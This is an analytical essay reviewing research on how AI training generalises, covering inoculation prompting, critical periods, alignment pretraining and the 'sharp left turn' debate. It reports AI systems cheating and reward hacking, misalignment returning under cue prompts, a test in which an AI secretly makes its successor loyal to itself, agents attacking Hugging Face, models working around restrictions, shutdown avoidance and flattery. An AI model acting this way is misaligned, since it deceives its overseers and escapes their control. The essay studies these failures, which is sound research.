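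The method has also worked in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues report that it reduced misalignment by 75 to 90% in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments, and that Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. However, another group that repeated the Anthropic experiment found no measurable benefit. The method also worked in *Shallow Beliefs*. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated on nearly every task when the instruction was present, but almost never after it was removed.

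A model that misbehaves only when prompted to may also misbehave when given a similar prompt. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They trained GPT-4.1 on harmless facts, such as a liking for Wagner, that together match Hitler's biography, using the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name. With inoculation, seven of the ten models they trained did so at most 1% of the time when asked without an added instruction. But the rate was close to 100% when the researchers included the inoculation prompt, and it was also substantial when they included the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

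The researchers found the same weakness in other remedies:

| Training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with a cue from training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code mixed with 80% harmless conversations (GPT-4o) | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations (GPT-4o) | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Near 0% | 7.1% |

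The cue in the first two rows was a request to format the answer as Python code, and in the third it was a statement that the answer was for a class. Further training on harmless conversations was clearly the most effective remedy here.

Developers cannot easily guess every cue that will bring the behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the internal activity a prompt produces is a better predictor of this than the prompt's wording. The prompts that most strongly brought the behaviour back put the model in a state close to the one it had been in during inoculated training. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers marked the bad examples with an invented "quarantine" token, but ordinary English synonyms for it often brought the misalignment back.

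Inoculation can also fail because the instruction is too weak. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that many inoculation prompts don't get the model to show the unwanted trait, perhaps because it refuses, and that the method works better when they do. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites evidence that part of the benefit comes from having any fixed prompt in training that is absent later. This seems to conflict with Tan and colleagues' finding that an irrelevant prompt did not help. How much of the benefit comes from this may depend on the task.

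Some changes to training make the hidden behaviour rarer. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers instead of another model's, the inoculation prompt triggered misalignment 11.6% of the time, down from 21.6%. Including written reasoning in the training examples also helped. Anthropic's reinforcement learning had both features, which may be why inoculation worked well there. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes adding clean examples under neutral, unrelated and opposite instructions, so that fewer prompts trigger the misbehaviour.

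Breeding has a partial counterpart to inoculation. Suppose a farmer wants hens that grow heavy by using their feed better, not by eating more. If the hens eat freely, choosing the heaviest favours large appetites. But if the farmer makes every hen eat the same large ration, appetite no longer affects weight, so choosing the heaviest favours hens that use their feed well. In both cases, the unwanted behaviour is present during selection, but the conditions explain it. Biologists also allow for covariances that depend on the environment. For example, *The alignment between phenotypic plasticity, the major axis of genetic variation* estimates a separate G for each set of rearing conditions.

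The comparison with hens doesn't extend to the hidden trigger. Hens that return to free feeding have whatever appetites they inherited, and seeing a ration would not make them ravenous. The inoculated model, however, has learned to connect the instruction with the behaviour, so the instruction can bring the behaviour back. Even the defence of the breeding comparison cites inoculation prompting as an example of something researchers discover by experiment rather than by analogy.

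### Whether docility can be bred in

Christiano's breeding argument implies that training for docility will produce docility well beyond the training examples. Emergent misalignment gives this some support, because it shows that narrow training can change a model's general character, and the effects of good training spread too. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned model's good behaviour on their tests with about 200 examples of secure code. Benign examples on other subjects could do the same. In their reinforcement learning experiments, models with earlier safety training also became less misaligned than models without it, but such training made little difference in ordinary fine-tuning.

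But the good behaviour did not always extend to new settings. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their cheating models safety training on prompts that resembled ordinary chats. Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment then disappeared on tests that also resembled chats, while up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent. This counts against the prediction, since the change of setting was modest and developers already use models as agents. However, this case is harder than Christiano's because the models had already learned to misbehave, and a breeder of friendly animals would not normally start by breeding for aggression. A fairer test would be to give safety training to a model that had not learned to cheat, then compare its behaviour in chats and agentic work.

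The warmth experiments suggest that training a model to be docile might also make it agree with its overseers' mistakes. A docile model is supposed to let people correct it, but people sometimes correct a model when it is right. If the model agrees with them anyway, they are less likely to learn from it that something has gone wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, much as the farmer could select for both weight and eggs. The farmer's hens then gained weight more slowly, and it is not yet known whether a model trained for both traits would similarly end up less warm.

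## Experiments on the timing and order of training

The order of training matters much more if training resembles childhood than if it resembles dog breeding, which changes what a puppy inherits rather than the order in which it learns things. If training resembles childhood, gaps in early training should do lasting damage, abilities should appear in roughly the order in which children acquire them, and values taught early should outlast values taught late.

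### Early damage to vision

Many animals have a critical period, an early stage after which they can no longer make up for missing experience. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in the 1960s that covering one of a kitten's eyes early in life permanently damaged vision in that eye. Similarly, children who have cataracts removed recover less sight if the cataracts appeared earlier or lasted longer. The usual explanation is that chemical changes in the ageing brain reduce its plasticity, its ability to form new connections.

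Artificial networks have no such chemistry, but Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, found they can have critical periods too. They trained networks to sort small colour photographs into ten categories. To imitate a cataract, they blurred each picture by shrinking it from 32 pixels across to 8 and enlarging it again. After a certain number of passes through the data, they switched to sharp pictures and trained for another 160 passes, so every network had the same amount of practice on them.

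Networks recovered if the blur ended early. If it lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, they never caught up, and the worst had about three times the error rate of a network trained only on sharp pictures. The researchers also blurred the pictures for 40 passes, starting at different times. This did the most harm around the 30th pass, while the network was still improving quickly, and little or no harm later. Experiments that covered one of a kitten's eyes for 10 to 12 days at different ages produced a similar curve.

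Networks that began training with upside-down pictures or shuffled labels soon recovered with no lasting harm, much as adults adapt to goggles that invert their view. Even replacing the pictures with random noise did less damage than blurring them. Achille and colleagues attribute this to the network learning nothing about pictures from noise, but learning from blurred pictures that pictures have no fine detail.

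Achille and colleagues looked for changes inside the networks by measuring Fisher information, which is how strongly a network's output responds to small changes in its weights. In normal training, Fisher information rose quickly and then fell, even as accuracy kept improving, and the network was most vulnerable to blur when Fisher information was high. A network trained on sharp pictures relied mostly on its middle layers. After a long period of blur, the network relied on its last layers instead, and its middle layers stayed underdeveloped even when the pictures became sharp. Achille and colleagues concluded that a network loses its ability to redistribute work between layers. The match between the curves for Fisher information and vulnerability to blur supports this explanation but does not prove it.

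The critical period also appeared when the learning rate was constant. This is evidence against a simpler explanation, that later steps are too small to repair early damage because developers usually reduce the learning rate during training. The critical period was more pronounced in deeper networks.

### A critical period in a few equations

*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) tests for the effect in deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse with equations. Each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. The network in the paper had two separate pathways, like two eyes, and added their outputs.

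Suppose pathways A and B each have two weights, all starting at 0.1, the input is 1, and the correct output is 1. A pathway's output is the product of its weights, so each pathway contributes 0.01 and the total is 0.98 too low. The push on each weight is the other weight in its pathway multiplied by the remaining error, or 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098. If the experimenter blocks B until A contributes 0.98, the remaining error is 0.01 once B is unblocked. The push on B's weights is then 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, about a hundredth of what it was at the start. A's weights have grown to about 0.99, so the push on them is about ten times as strong as the push on B's, and A learns nearly all of the rest.

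Greater depth increases A's advantage. With four weights in each pathway, the push on each weight depends on the product of the other three, so A's weights would get a push about 1,000 times as strong as B's.

When Kleinman and colleagues blocked one pathway of a simulated network early in training, the other pathway learned everything, but blocking it late made almost no difference. They also simulated a classic experiment in which a researcher closed one of an animal's eyes and damaged a small part of the other eye's retina. To represent the damage, they removed one feature from the open pathway, and the blocked pathway later learned only that feature.

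*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) points out that this kind of critical period depends on an artificial defect in one half of a network, which the other half compensates for. The whole two-pathway network still learns its task, whereas the blurred network stayed less accurate. But Kleinman and colleagues also found that a second model, which filled in missing numbers in a table, did worse at its final task if it was first trained on certain other tasks, especially when the network was deep.

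The biological prediction that early deprivation can do lasting damage therefore held. Machine learning researchers had generally found that training a network on related data first helps, so they had less reason to expect harm from starting with slightly blurred versions of the same pictures.

Deprivation does not always prevent an ability from developing. *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* describes experiments in which monkeys grew up without seeing faces. They could still tell faces apart, although they looked at faces less readily than other monkeys and lacked the usual face-selective brain regions. An artificial network trained without faces still developed a part that responded selectively to them. Training on other objects apparently gives a network much of what it needs to recognize faces. To find out whether face recognition has a critical period, researchers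 would have to introduce faces at different stages of training and check whether networks that see them late catch up.

### Learning a second language late

People usually learn a second language less well if they start after childhood. They are also less likely to forget their first language if they stop hearing it as adults than as children. One study found that Korean-born adults adopted by French families as children no longer recognized Korean, although some had lived in Korea for up to eight years.

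Some researchers think critical period effects in language learning come from a built-in change in the brain, while others think that learning one language well makes any learner less flexible. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, tested the second explanation on two kinds of small language model. They used 600 million tokens of English and the same amount of either German or Finnish. Some models trained on both languages from the beginning, while others made six passes through the first language before starting the second.

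Language models that started training on English after their first language learned English as well as models trained on both languages together, or slightly better. If language models had a human-like critical period, the later start would have made them learn English less well. These models also forgot their first language quickly and almost completely, even after 48 passes through the first-language data. Models that kept training on the first language alongside the second did not forget it.

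The researchers then reduced the models' plasticity with a method called elastic weight consolidation. It makes changing a weight costly if that weight was important for the first language:

total loss = loss on the second language + λ × sum of (importance × change²)

A weight's importance is its Fisher information, the quantity Achille and colleagues had measured. λ sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, the models kept much of their first language but learned English considerably worse, as people do. A higher λ protected the first language better and made English harder to learn.

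The comparison with children therefore failed for ordinary training and held only after the researchers built in the missing mechanism. They acknowledge one possible objection, that they reset the learning rate when the second language began. This is standard in fine-tuning, but it may have made the models more flexible than a learner who continues without a reset.

In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025), Koga, Kando and Miyao trained speech models on recordings of speech to children and tested whether they could tell similar sounds apart. Models that started the second language later tended to do better in it, and a longer period with the first language did not protect it from being forgotten. But *Lost but not erased* (2026) found lasting traces of an abandoned first language in speech models whose plasticity never changed,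 which suggests that a model can lose most of its ability in a language and still keep some effects of having learned it. People adopted abroad as children also keep such traces. Since the models kept them without a change in plasticity, the traces alone are not evidence of a biological critical period.

### Starting with a short memory

Children learn grammar even though they remember less of a sentence than adults do. The psychologist Elissa Newport proposed that this limit helps them, because they have to learn short, simple patterns first. In *Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition*, Mita, Yoshida and Oseki (2025) tried to give a small language model the same advantage.

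In one experiment, researchers reduced the attention a model paid to distant words, then relaxed the limit over ten passes through the data. They multiplied the attention to each word by e^(−slope × distance). With a slope of 0.5, a word ten places back gets less than 1% of the attention it would otherwise receive. With a slope of 0.05, it gets about 61%. Lowering the slope during training therefore gives the model a longer memory.

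The training data was either five million words of speech to children or half a million sentences from Wikipedia. The test was to pick the grammatical sentence from each pair, so guessing would score 50%.

| Memory during training | Trained on speech to children | Trained on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 56.5% | 54.7% |
| Fixed limit | 56.8% | 54.7% |
| Limit gradually relaxed | 62.2% | 59.1% |
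| Limit gradually tightened | 56.5% | 52.9% |

Tightening the limit gave no benefit, so the improvement came from relaxing it and not merely from changing it. This supports the comparison with children, which had suggested both the method and the direction. But the improvement was uneven. Scores on subject-verb agreement stayed close to 50% under every schedule. On sentences that omit a repeated word, as in "Mark fixed one canal, and Roger fixed more", models trained on speech to children scored 73.3% without a limit and 43.1% with one that was relaxed during training. These sentences depend on distant words, which the limited models could barely use early in training.

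It is uncertain whether the method would help a large model. The model in these experiments had four layers, and its training data was tiny by current standards. Large models are trained on so much text that they may learn the short patterns anyway.

### Whether models learn in a child's order

Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, asked whether language models, without any help, go through the same learning stages as children. They trained 48 copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from different random starting weights and tested them every 100 steps on 96 language skills. The copies performed better than chance on 64 of the skills and learned them in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.74 between pairs of copies (1 would mean identical orders).

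The researchers then compared the models with 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged from 18 months to nearly six years. The children produced simple sentences first, then questions with words such as "what", then relative clauses such as "the boy that I saw". The models' tests measured whether they matched verbs to subjects in these three kinds of sentence. In 46 of the 48 models, the order matched the children's. Three skills can come in six orders, so a random order would give about eight matches.

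The match is limited evidence that children and models learn in similar ways. Simple sentences are more common and easier than relative clauses, so any learner that improves with practice might master them first. The comparison also covers only three skills, which the researchers measured differently in the two groups. They recorded what the children said, but compared the probabilities the models gave to correct and incorrect sentences.

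The models also reached the last stage by a shortcut. In "The cat of the lady is hungry", both nouns are singular, so a model can choose "is" by looking at the nearer one. If "the lady" becomes "the ladies", the nearer noun would give the wrong verb, and the model has to use the grammar of the sentence. On the hardest sentences with mismatched nouns, the models never did better than chance. A larger GPT-2 trained on far more text got over 75% right, so the smaller models failed at least partly because they had too little training.

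The models improved on all three skills from the first few hundred steps, at different speeds, rather than finishing one stage before starting the next. Researchers can't test toddlers often enough to find out whether children do the same. The models learned these three skills in the same order as children, but probably because of the frequency and difficulty of the sentences rather than a shared programme of development.

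### Teaching values early

Applied to alignment, the childhood comparison suggests that developers should teach good values during pretraining instead of adding them at the end. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of text. For one model, the researchers removed nearly all text about AI. For others, they added invented articles, stories and research papers in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in dangerous situations. The added text made up about 1% of the total when they spread it throughout training.

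Each model then chose between two actions in thousands of situations. In one, an AI system designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' aims or secretly loyal to the system's own. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action. The second column gives results after fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Text used in training | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
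|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 35% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 31% |
| Badly behaved AI added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Badly behaved AI added in the last 1% | 74% | 46% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Well-behaved AI added in the last 9% | 6% | 24% |
| Well-behaved AI added in the last 1% | 1% | 15% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. It also worked on 1,503 questions about situations the invented documents were not written to cover. On these questions, the rate before fine-tuning fell from 40% to 6%. Much of the benefit remained after fine-tuning, but average scores on tests of ability fell by two to four percentage points.

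Good examples did not need to come early to help, though. When they were added only in the last 1% of training, they worked nearly as well after fine-tuning as good examples throughout, with about a tenth as much invented text. Their effect also lasted better than that of the same amount of text spread over the last 9%. The results for bad examples fit the childhood comparison even less well. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI throughout ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for fine-tuning to remove. However, they trained only one model of each kind, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

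Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied the timing more directly. They trained three models, each with 1.7 billion weights, on safe text. After 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, they added examples of refusals and harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger. They trained a fourth model on safe text alone.

Under ordinary use, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest before any fine-tuning, and the model that saw only safe text was the least safe. After harmless fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 20% worked best. Starting immediately was best only with a method of generating text that discards continuations the model associates with a warning tag. Models that started earlier also saw more safety text in total, but seeing more of it did not consistently make them safer. One possible reason waiting helped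 is that a model needs some general understanding of language before it can learn more than shallow rules about safety.

### What survives later training

Early training is useful only if later training doesn't undo its effects. Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programs, and the models' choices barely changed. But when they fine-tuned the models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, all of them developed emergent misalignment. The models trained earlier on text about well-behaved AI were no more resistant than the others.

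Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data seems to have a more lasting effect than teaching good behaviour. *DETER* (2026) reports that models trained without text about biological threats can still lack that knowledge after extensive fine-tuning meant to restore it. It also cites evidence that filtering works less well if it starts late. A well-behaved model may still be capable of bad behaviour, so fine-tuning only has to change which behaviour it produces, whereas a model that never learned the biology has to learn it from the new examples. This is a reason to start filtering early, but it has little to do with the model's character.

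Early training can also influence how a model interprets later training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens about a "Charter" it should follow. They then fine-tuned it on examples in which following the Charter and maximizing profit always led to the same action, so the examples fit either motive. The model followed the Charter 90% of the time. This fits the childhood argument's prediction that a model adopts a goal more readily if it already has the concept, although the Charter text may have taught the motive as well as the concept.

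The effect was weaker when the training text only described a behaviour and neither stage included direct examples of it. A developer who wants a model to admit its mistakes should therefore include examples of it doing so in the training data, not just text saying that it does.

None of these experiments settles what happens after the long reinforcement learning that current frontier models receive. Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, the kind most likely to reward a model for cheating.

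### Why vision and language gave different answers

The vision and language experiments tested different kinds of early experience, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Blur removes the fine detail that the middle layers would have learned to use, and the later layers learn to work without it. German contains words, grammar and long sentences, so much of what a model learns from it is also useful for English. Even training first on the programming language Java improved scores on an English grammar test more than training first on most human languages did.

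In this respect, a second language is more like the upside-down pictures, which also did no lasting harm. The language equivalent of blur would be text missing some basic structure, such as sentences with their words in random order. If a model trained first on scrambled sentences never caught up after switching to normal ones, the difference between the results would come from the kind of deprivation rather than the subject being learned. Constantinescu and colleagues did not test this. The closest human evidence is that deaf people who first learn a sign language after early childhood often have lasting difficulty with its grammar.

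The size of the network may matter too. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) trained language models with 100 million to a billion weights, and kept them small relative to the amount of data. Models that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish consistently ended up worse at English than models that began with English. The English-first models also trained on more English in total, so the difference isn't purely an effect of order. Still, it suggests that a network with little spare capacity has more trouble learning new material later in training.

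The most important difference between raising a child and training an ordinary language model is that the model stays plastic. This makes early gaps easier to fill, if the rest of the training covered similar material, but it also makes good early training easier to overwrite. The models that kept their first language were those that continued to train on it, so developers should keep examples of good behaviour in every later stage of training. They could instead protect the relevant weights, as elastic weight consolidation does, but this would make it harder to train the model on anything else that depends on those weights, including corrections to values the developers got wrong.

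## What successive frontier models have shown

Nearly all of these experiments used models much weaker than the best available at the time. The main prediction about the strongest models is the sharp left turn, a sudden jump in an AI's abilities during which its alignment fails to carry over. No small experiment can test this, so the evidence must come from watching frontier models as developers build them.

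### The predicted jump

Soares described the sharp left turn in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares predicted that a team would eventually build an AI system that generalises so far beyond its training that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology without being trained in each, just as humans reached the Moon without being bred for rocket engineering. At the same moment, Soares wrote, the system's good behaviour would prove shallow.

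Both parts of the prediction come from human history. With machines, humans can travel faster and higher and carry far more than any other animal. They gained these abilities very quickly by evolutionary standards, but their goals did not change to match. Contraception is again the standard example.

Soares also explains why abilities should carry over when goals do not. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so training keeps pulling a system towards general competence. Nothing similar pulls it towards its developers' goals, because a system can pursue almost any goal competently. Soares imagines a company that trains an AI system in video games, where it learns to let certain characters remove it from play. After the jump, the system still avoids wishful thinking, because clear thinking is useful for any goal, but it stops accepting removal, because it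 cannot achieve anything once removed.

This prediction is hard to test before it comes true. Soares said in advance that a model's good answers to moral questions would be little evidence against the prediction, which is reasonable, since a model can know what people consider right without caring about it. But Soares also expected most sceptics to stay sceptical until it was too late, and called this an inconvenient property of the theory. A model passing important thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn was one observation that might change Soares's mind, but Soares did not name the thresholds, so a defender of the theory can always say that the important ones are still ahead.

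### Whether culture explains the human jump

Pope argues that the human jump had a cause that AI training lacks. A brain makes roughly 1.2 billion updates in a generation, and death erased all of them until culture began to preserve some. If only one in 10,000 survives, each generation passes on about 120,000 updates, while natural selection takes a single step. Culture would therefore advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution, even if individual brains improved only gradually.

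Developers spend most of their computation on a few large training runs and keep the resulting weights, so they do not throw away learning on this scale. They usually train each new generation of models from scratch, which loses earlier learning somewhat as death does, but reusing the old training would gain them little. If each model uses four times as much computation as the one before, all its predecessors together used only a third as much as it does, so recovering everything they learned would be worth about a third of one training run. Pope also notes that OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation, which would be difficult if abilities arrived in unpredictable leaps.

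Pope thought progress could still be rapid, because AI systems might speed up AI research or collect new training data much faster than people can. Pope expected either process to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, and expected alignment methods to mostly keep working throughout.

Kulveit objected in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* that animals were never as cut off from their parents' learning as Pope assumes. Young animals imitate adults, and beavers inherit dams. In some regions of a monkey's brain, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey makes a hand movement and when it watches another do so, and these neurons seem to be for copying. If passing on more learning was so valuable, it is odd that monkeys did not do much more of it.

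The size of Pope's estimate depends heavily on this point. If our ancestors already passed on one update in a million before culture took off, they passed on 1,200 updates per generation, and reaching 120,000 was a hundredfold increase. That is still large, but a thousand times smaller than Pope's figure.

Kulveit suggests that culture may instead have started a second evolutionary search, in which ideas compete and spread between brains, and that this search found fire, language and trade. To show how suddenly this could happen, Kulveit imagines a world in which repeating a particular string of 128 bits casts a spell that greatly improves an animal's chances of reproducing. Our ancestors might have had ample capacity to pass on such a string for a million years without finding it. If something similar is true of AI, a small discovery could produce a large jump. Kulveit argues that nobody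 understands the human case well enough to use it as reassurance, but does not claim that AI will follow the same pattern.

I think Kulveit wins this exchange on the biology, but the victory does not help Soares much.

If nobody knows why humans pulled so far ahead of other animals, their history is weak evidence both for and against a jump in AI. A change can also be sudden compared with the pace of natural selection but far too slow for anyone living through it to notice. A commenter on Kulveit's post pointed out that *Homo sapiens* appeared around 300,000 years ago but began farming only about 12,000 years ago.

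In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes gives a different explanation of how a jump could happen. Byrnes objects that Pope considers only how ideas spread, when progress also requires people to judge which ideas are good and keep building on them. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. Byrnes calls this autonomous learning and argues that the language models then available could hardly do it. They could notice a mistake during a conversation, but they lost the correction when the conversation ended.

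An AI system that could do all of this in any field might go far beyond human knowledge. It would also keep inventing new options for itself, as humans did in Byrnes's story of the absent designer, and so move further from the situations in which its developers trained it. Byrnes expected the change to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years. His version is therefore easier to check than Soares's, since outsiders should be able to see the abilities develop.

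### Whether abilities have jumped

The clearest break in the trend came with reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI released the first in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results on four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best description was a one-off rise when reasoning models appeared, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before.

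| Measure | What it covers | Change with reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Scores on many tests, combined | Rise, then faster progress |
| Time horizon | Length of the software tasks a model can complete | Rise, then faster progress |
| Mathematics index | Several mathematics tests, combined | Rise, then faster progress |
| WeirdML | Unusual machine learning tasks, with five attempts and no outside tools | None found |

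The best model before September 2024 scored 130.0 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and OpenAI's o1-mini then scored 136.6. This was a modest jump, equal to about 13 months of progress at the earlier pace of 6 points a year. The record then rose steadily by about 14 points a year. From the start of 2025 to June 2026, no model beat the previous record by more than 3.2 points, which is less than three months of progress at the new pace.

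Time horizons rose quickly too. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, an organization that tests frontier models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model is expected to complete half the time. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to *METR Time Horizons* (2026), the doubling time had fallen from seven months to about three and a half. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), by a METR employee, noted that the old trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and reported that within weeks forecasts based on that trend looked much too low. METR's estimates are unreliable above 16 hours, so its tasks can no longer show whether the newest models' horizons have jumped.

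*METR Time Horizons* also gives a reason to expect the faster pace to end. Developers had been using a small share of their computation for reinforcement learning. Raising that share from 1% to 50% gives reinforcement learning 50 times as much computation without increasing the total, but developers can do this only once. This looks like a small version of Pope's bottleneck, in which a source of improvement that needs few extra resources goes unused until somebody finds a way to exploit it. Pope was right that AI had nothing like a 100,000-fold gain available, but it did have a smaller one.

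How sudden the change looks also depends on the scale used to measure it. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no scale of AI ability has equal steps the way a thermometer does, so nobody can say whether a gain from 130 to 137 is larger than one from 150 to 155. Lewis adds that the index and the time horizon may share the same distortions, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. The date of the change is also uncertain. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI put the break in its index at April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out.

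*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) shows that the growth rate of total revenue can also rise when no single company's growth rate does. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so their combined growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. Progress in the best available model could speed up in a similar way if a company whose models had always improved faster caught up with the leader.

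### The mathematics of 2026

Progress in mathematics looks much more like a jump. When Byrnes wrote about autonomous learning, AI had not proved any long-standing conjecture on its own. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*. The following month OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve approximately. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

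Steady improvement in ability can produce a sudden run of results. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the proof 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it will succeed 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90% of the time. From outside, steady improvement in each step would look like years of failure followed by many proofs. The forecasters who were surprised had mostly misjudged the timing. Benjamin Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that models would score 32% on the research-level test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and by September they had reached 94%.

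Soares's prediction depends little on whether the underlying ability rose smoothly. A developer who sees no useful proofs one year and hundreds the next has little time to prepare, and the same could happen with a dangerous ability. But Soares expected mastery of many fields to arrive together, and mathematics came first. It is also the field in which Byrnes expected AI to need the least judgement of its own, because a computer can check a formal proof. The agents that solved Navier–Stokes resemble the mathematicians in the locked building, but their success does not show that a similar group could make as much progress in law or military strategy, where no program can check their answers.

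AI has meanwhile started to speed up its own development, the first of Pope's two routes to rapid progress. METR examined this from inside the company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and faster growth in training computation did not explain the difference. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI's help accounts for 0.8 of the 2, or 40%. Pope expected progress to bend sharply upward at around the point where AI contributes more than people do, so on these figures the bend had not yet arrived.

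The figures are rough, with estimates of the speed-up ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falling to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Evolution is no guide to what happens then, because humans overtook other animals without redesigning their own brains.

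### Whether alignment kept up

The other part of the prediction is that good behaviour will fail as abilities grow. Three reports from the second half of 2026 bear on it:

- METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently more to learn how a test scored them than to steal its answers.
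- In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.
- In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely.

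These reports count against Pope's expectation that alignment methods would mostly keep working. The companies had trained these models to respect limits, but the models went past those limits in the kind of work they were being built to do. The reports also weaken Christiano's argument from breeding for docility.

These failures fit Soares's account only in part. Soares expected alignment to fail when ability leapt, and because a capable system would have its own goals to protect. The failures instead appeared while ability was rising fairly steadily, early enough for outside investigators to study them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also seem to have cared about their score, as the late o3 checkpoint did in the reward-seeking experiment, contrary to what the evolution argument predicts.

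The Axios report is the hardest to evaluate. The employees know the unreleased models better than outsiders do, but readers cannot check their observations, and the employees disagreed about whether the problem can be fixed. If their observations are right, the public record is already out of date, because a jump would happen inside a company before outsiders could measure it.

### Flattery and false statements

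Yudkowsky and Soares think familiar faults in chatbots already support the evolution argument. In an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that models seem to have acquired something like a basic drive to flatter, which goes wrong when a user is at risk of psychosis. They suggest that such shallow drives probably also help cause hallucinations, in which models confidently state falsehoods.

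The supplement itself gives a simpler explanation of the flattery, which is that developers often reinforced models for it. Suppose people who compare two comments on a poem prefer the more admiring one 60% of the time, whatever the quality of the poem. A model trained to win such comparisons will learn to praise poems. Anyone who knew that people enjoy praise could have predicted this without a biological analogy. The model has learned what its training rewarded, and the mistake is in the ratings. The evolution argument is about a different problem, a gap between what training rewards and the goals the system develops.

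The users at risk of psychosis are a better example for Yudkowsky and Soares. Few raters would knowingly reward a model for agreeing with someone's delusions, so the habit of agreeing has spread beyond the cases that people rated. That is a form of goal misgeneralization, but a habit can spread this way without being a drive, as it did when Hanada's network used snow as a sign of a dog. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training for warmth alone also made models agree more often with users' false beliefs.

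Developers could test the two explanations by training copies of the same model on ordinary conversations, using ratings that penalize undeserved praise for only one copy. If that copy also stopped agreeing with deluded users, the ratings would explain most of the problem. If it gave honest opinions of poems but still encouraged delusions, its flattery would look more like a separate drive that ratings of ordinary conversations cannot change.

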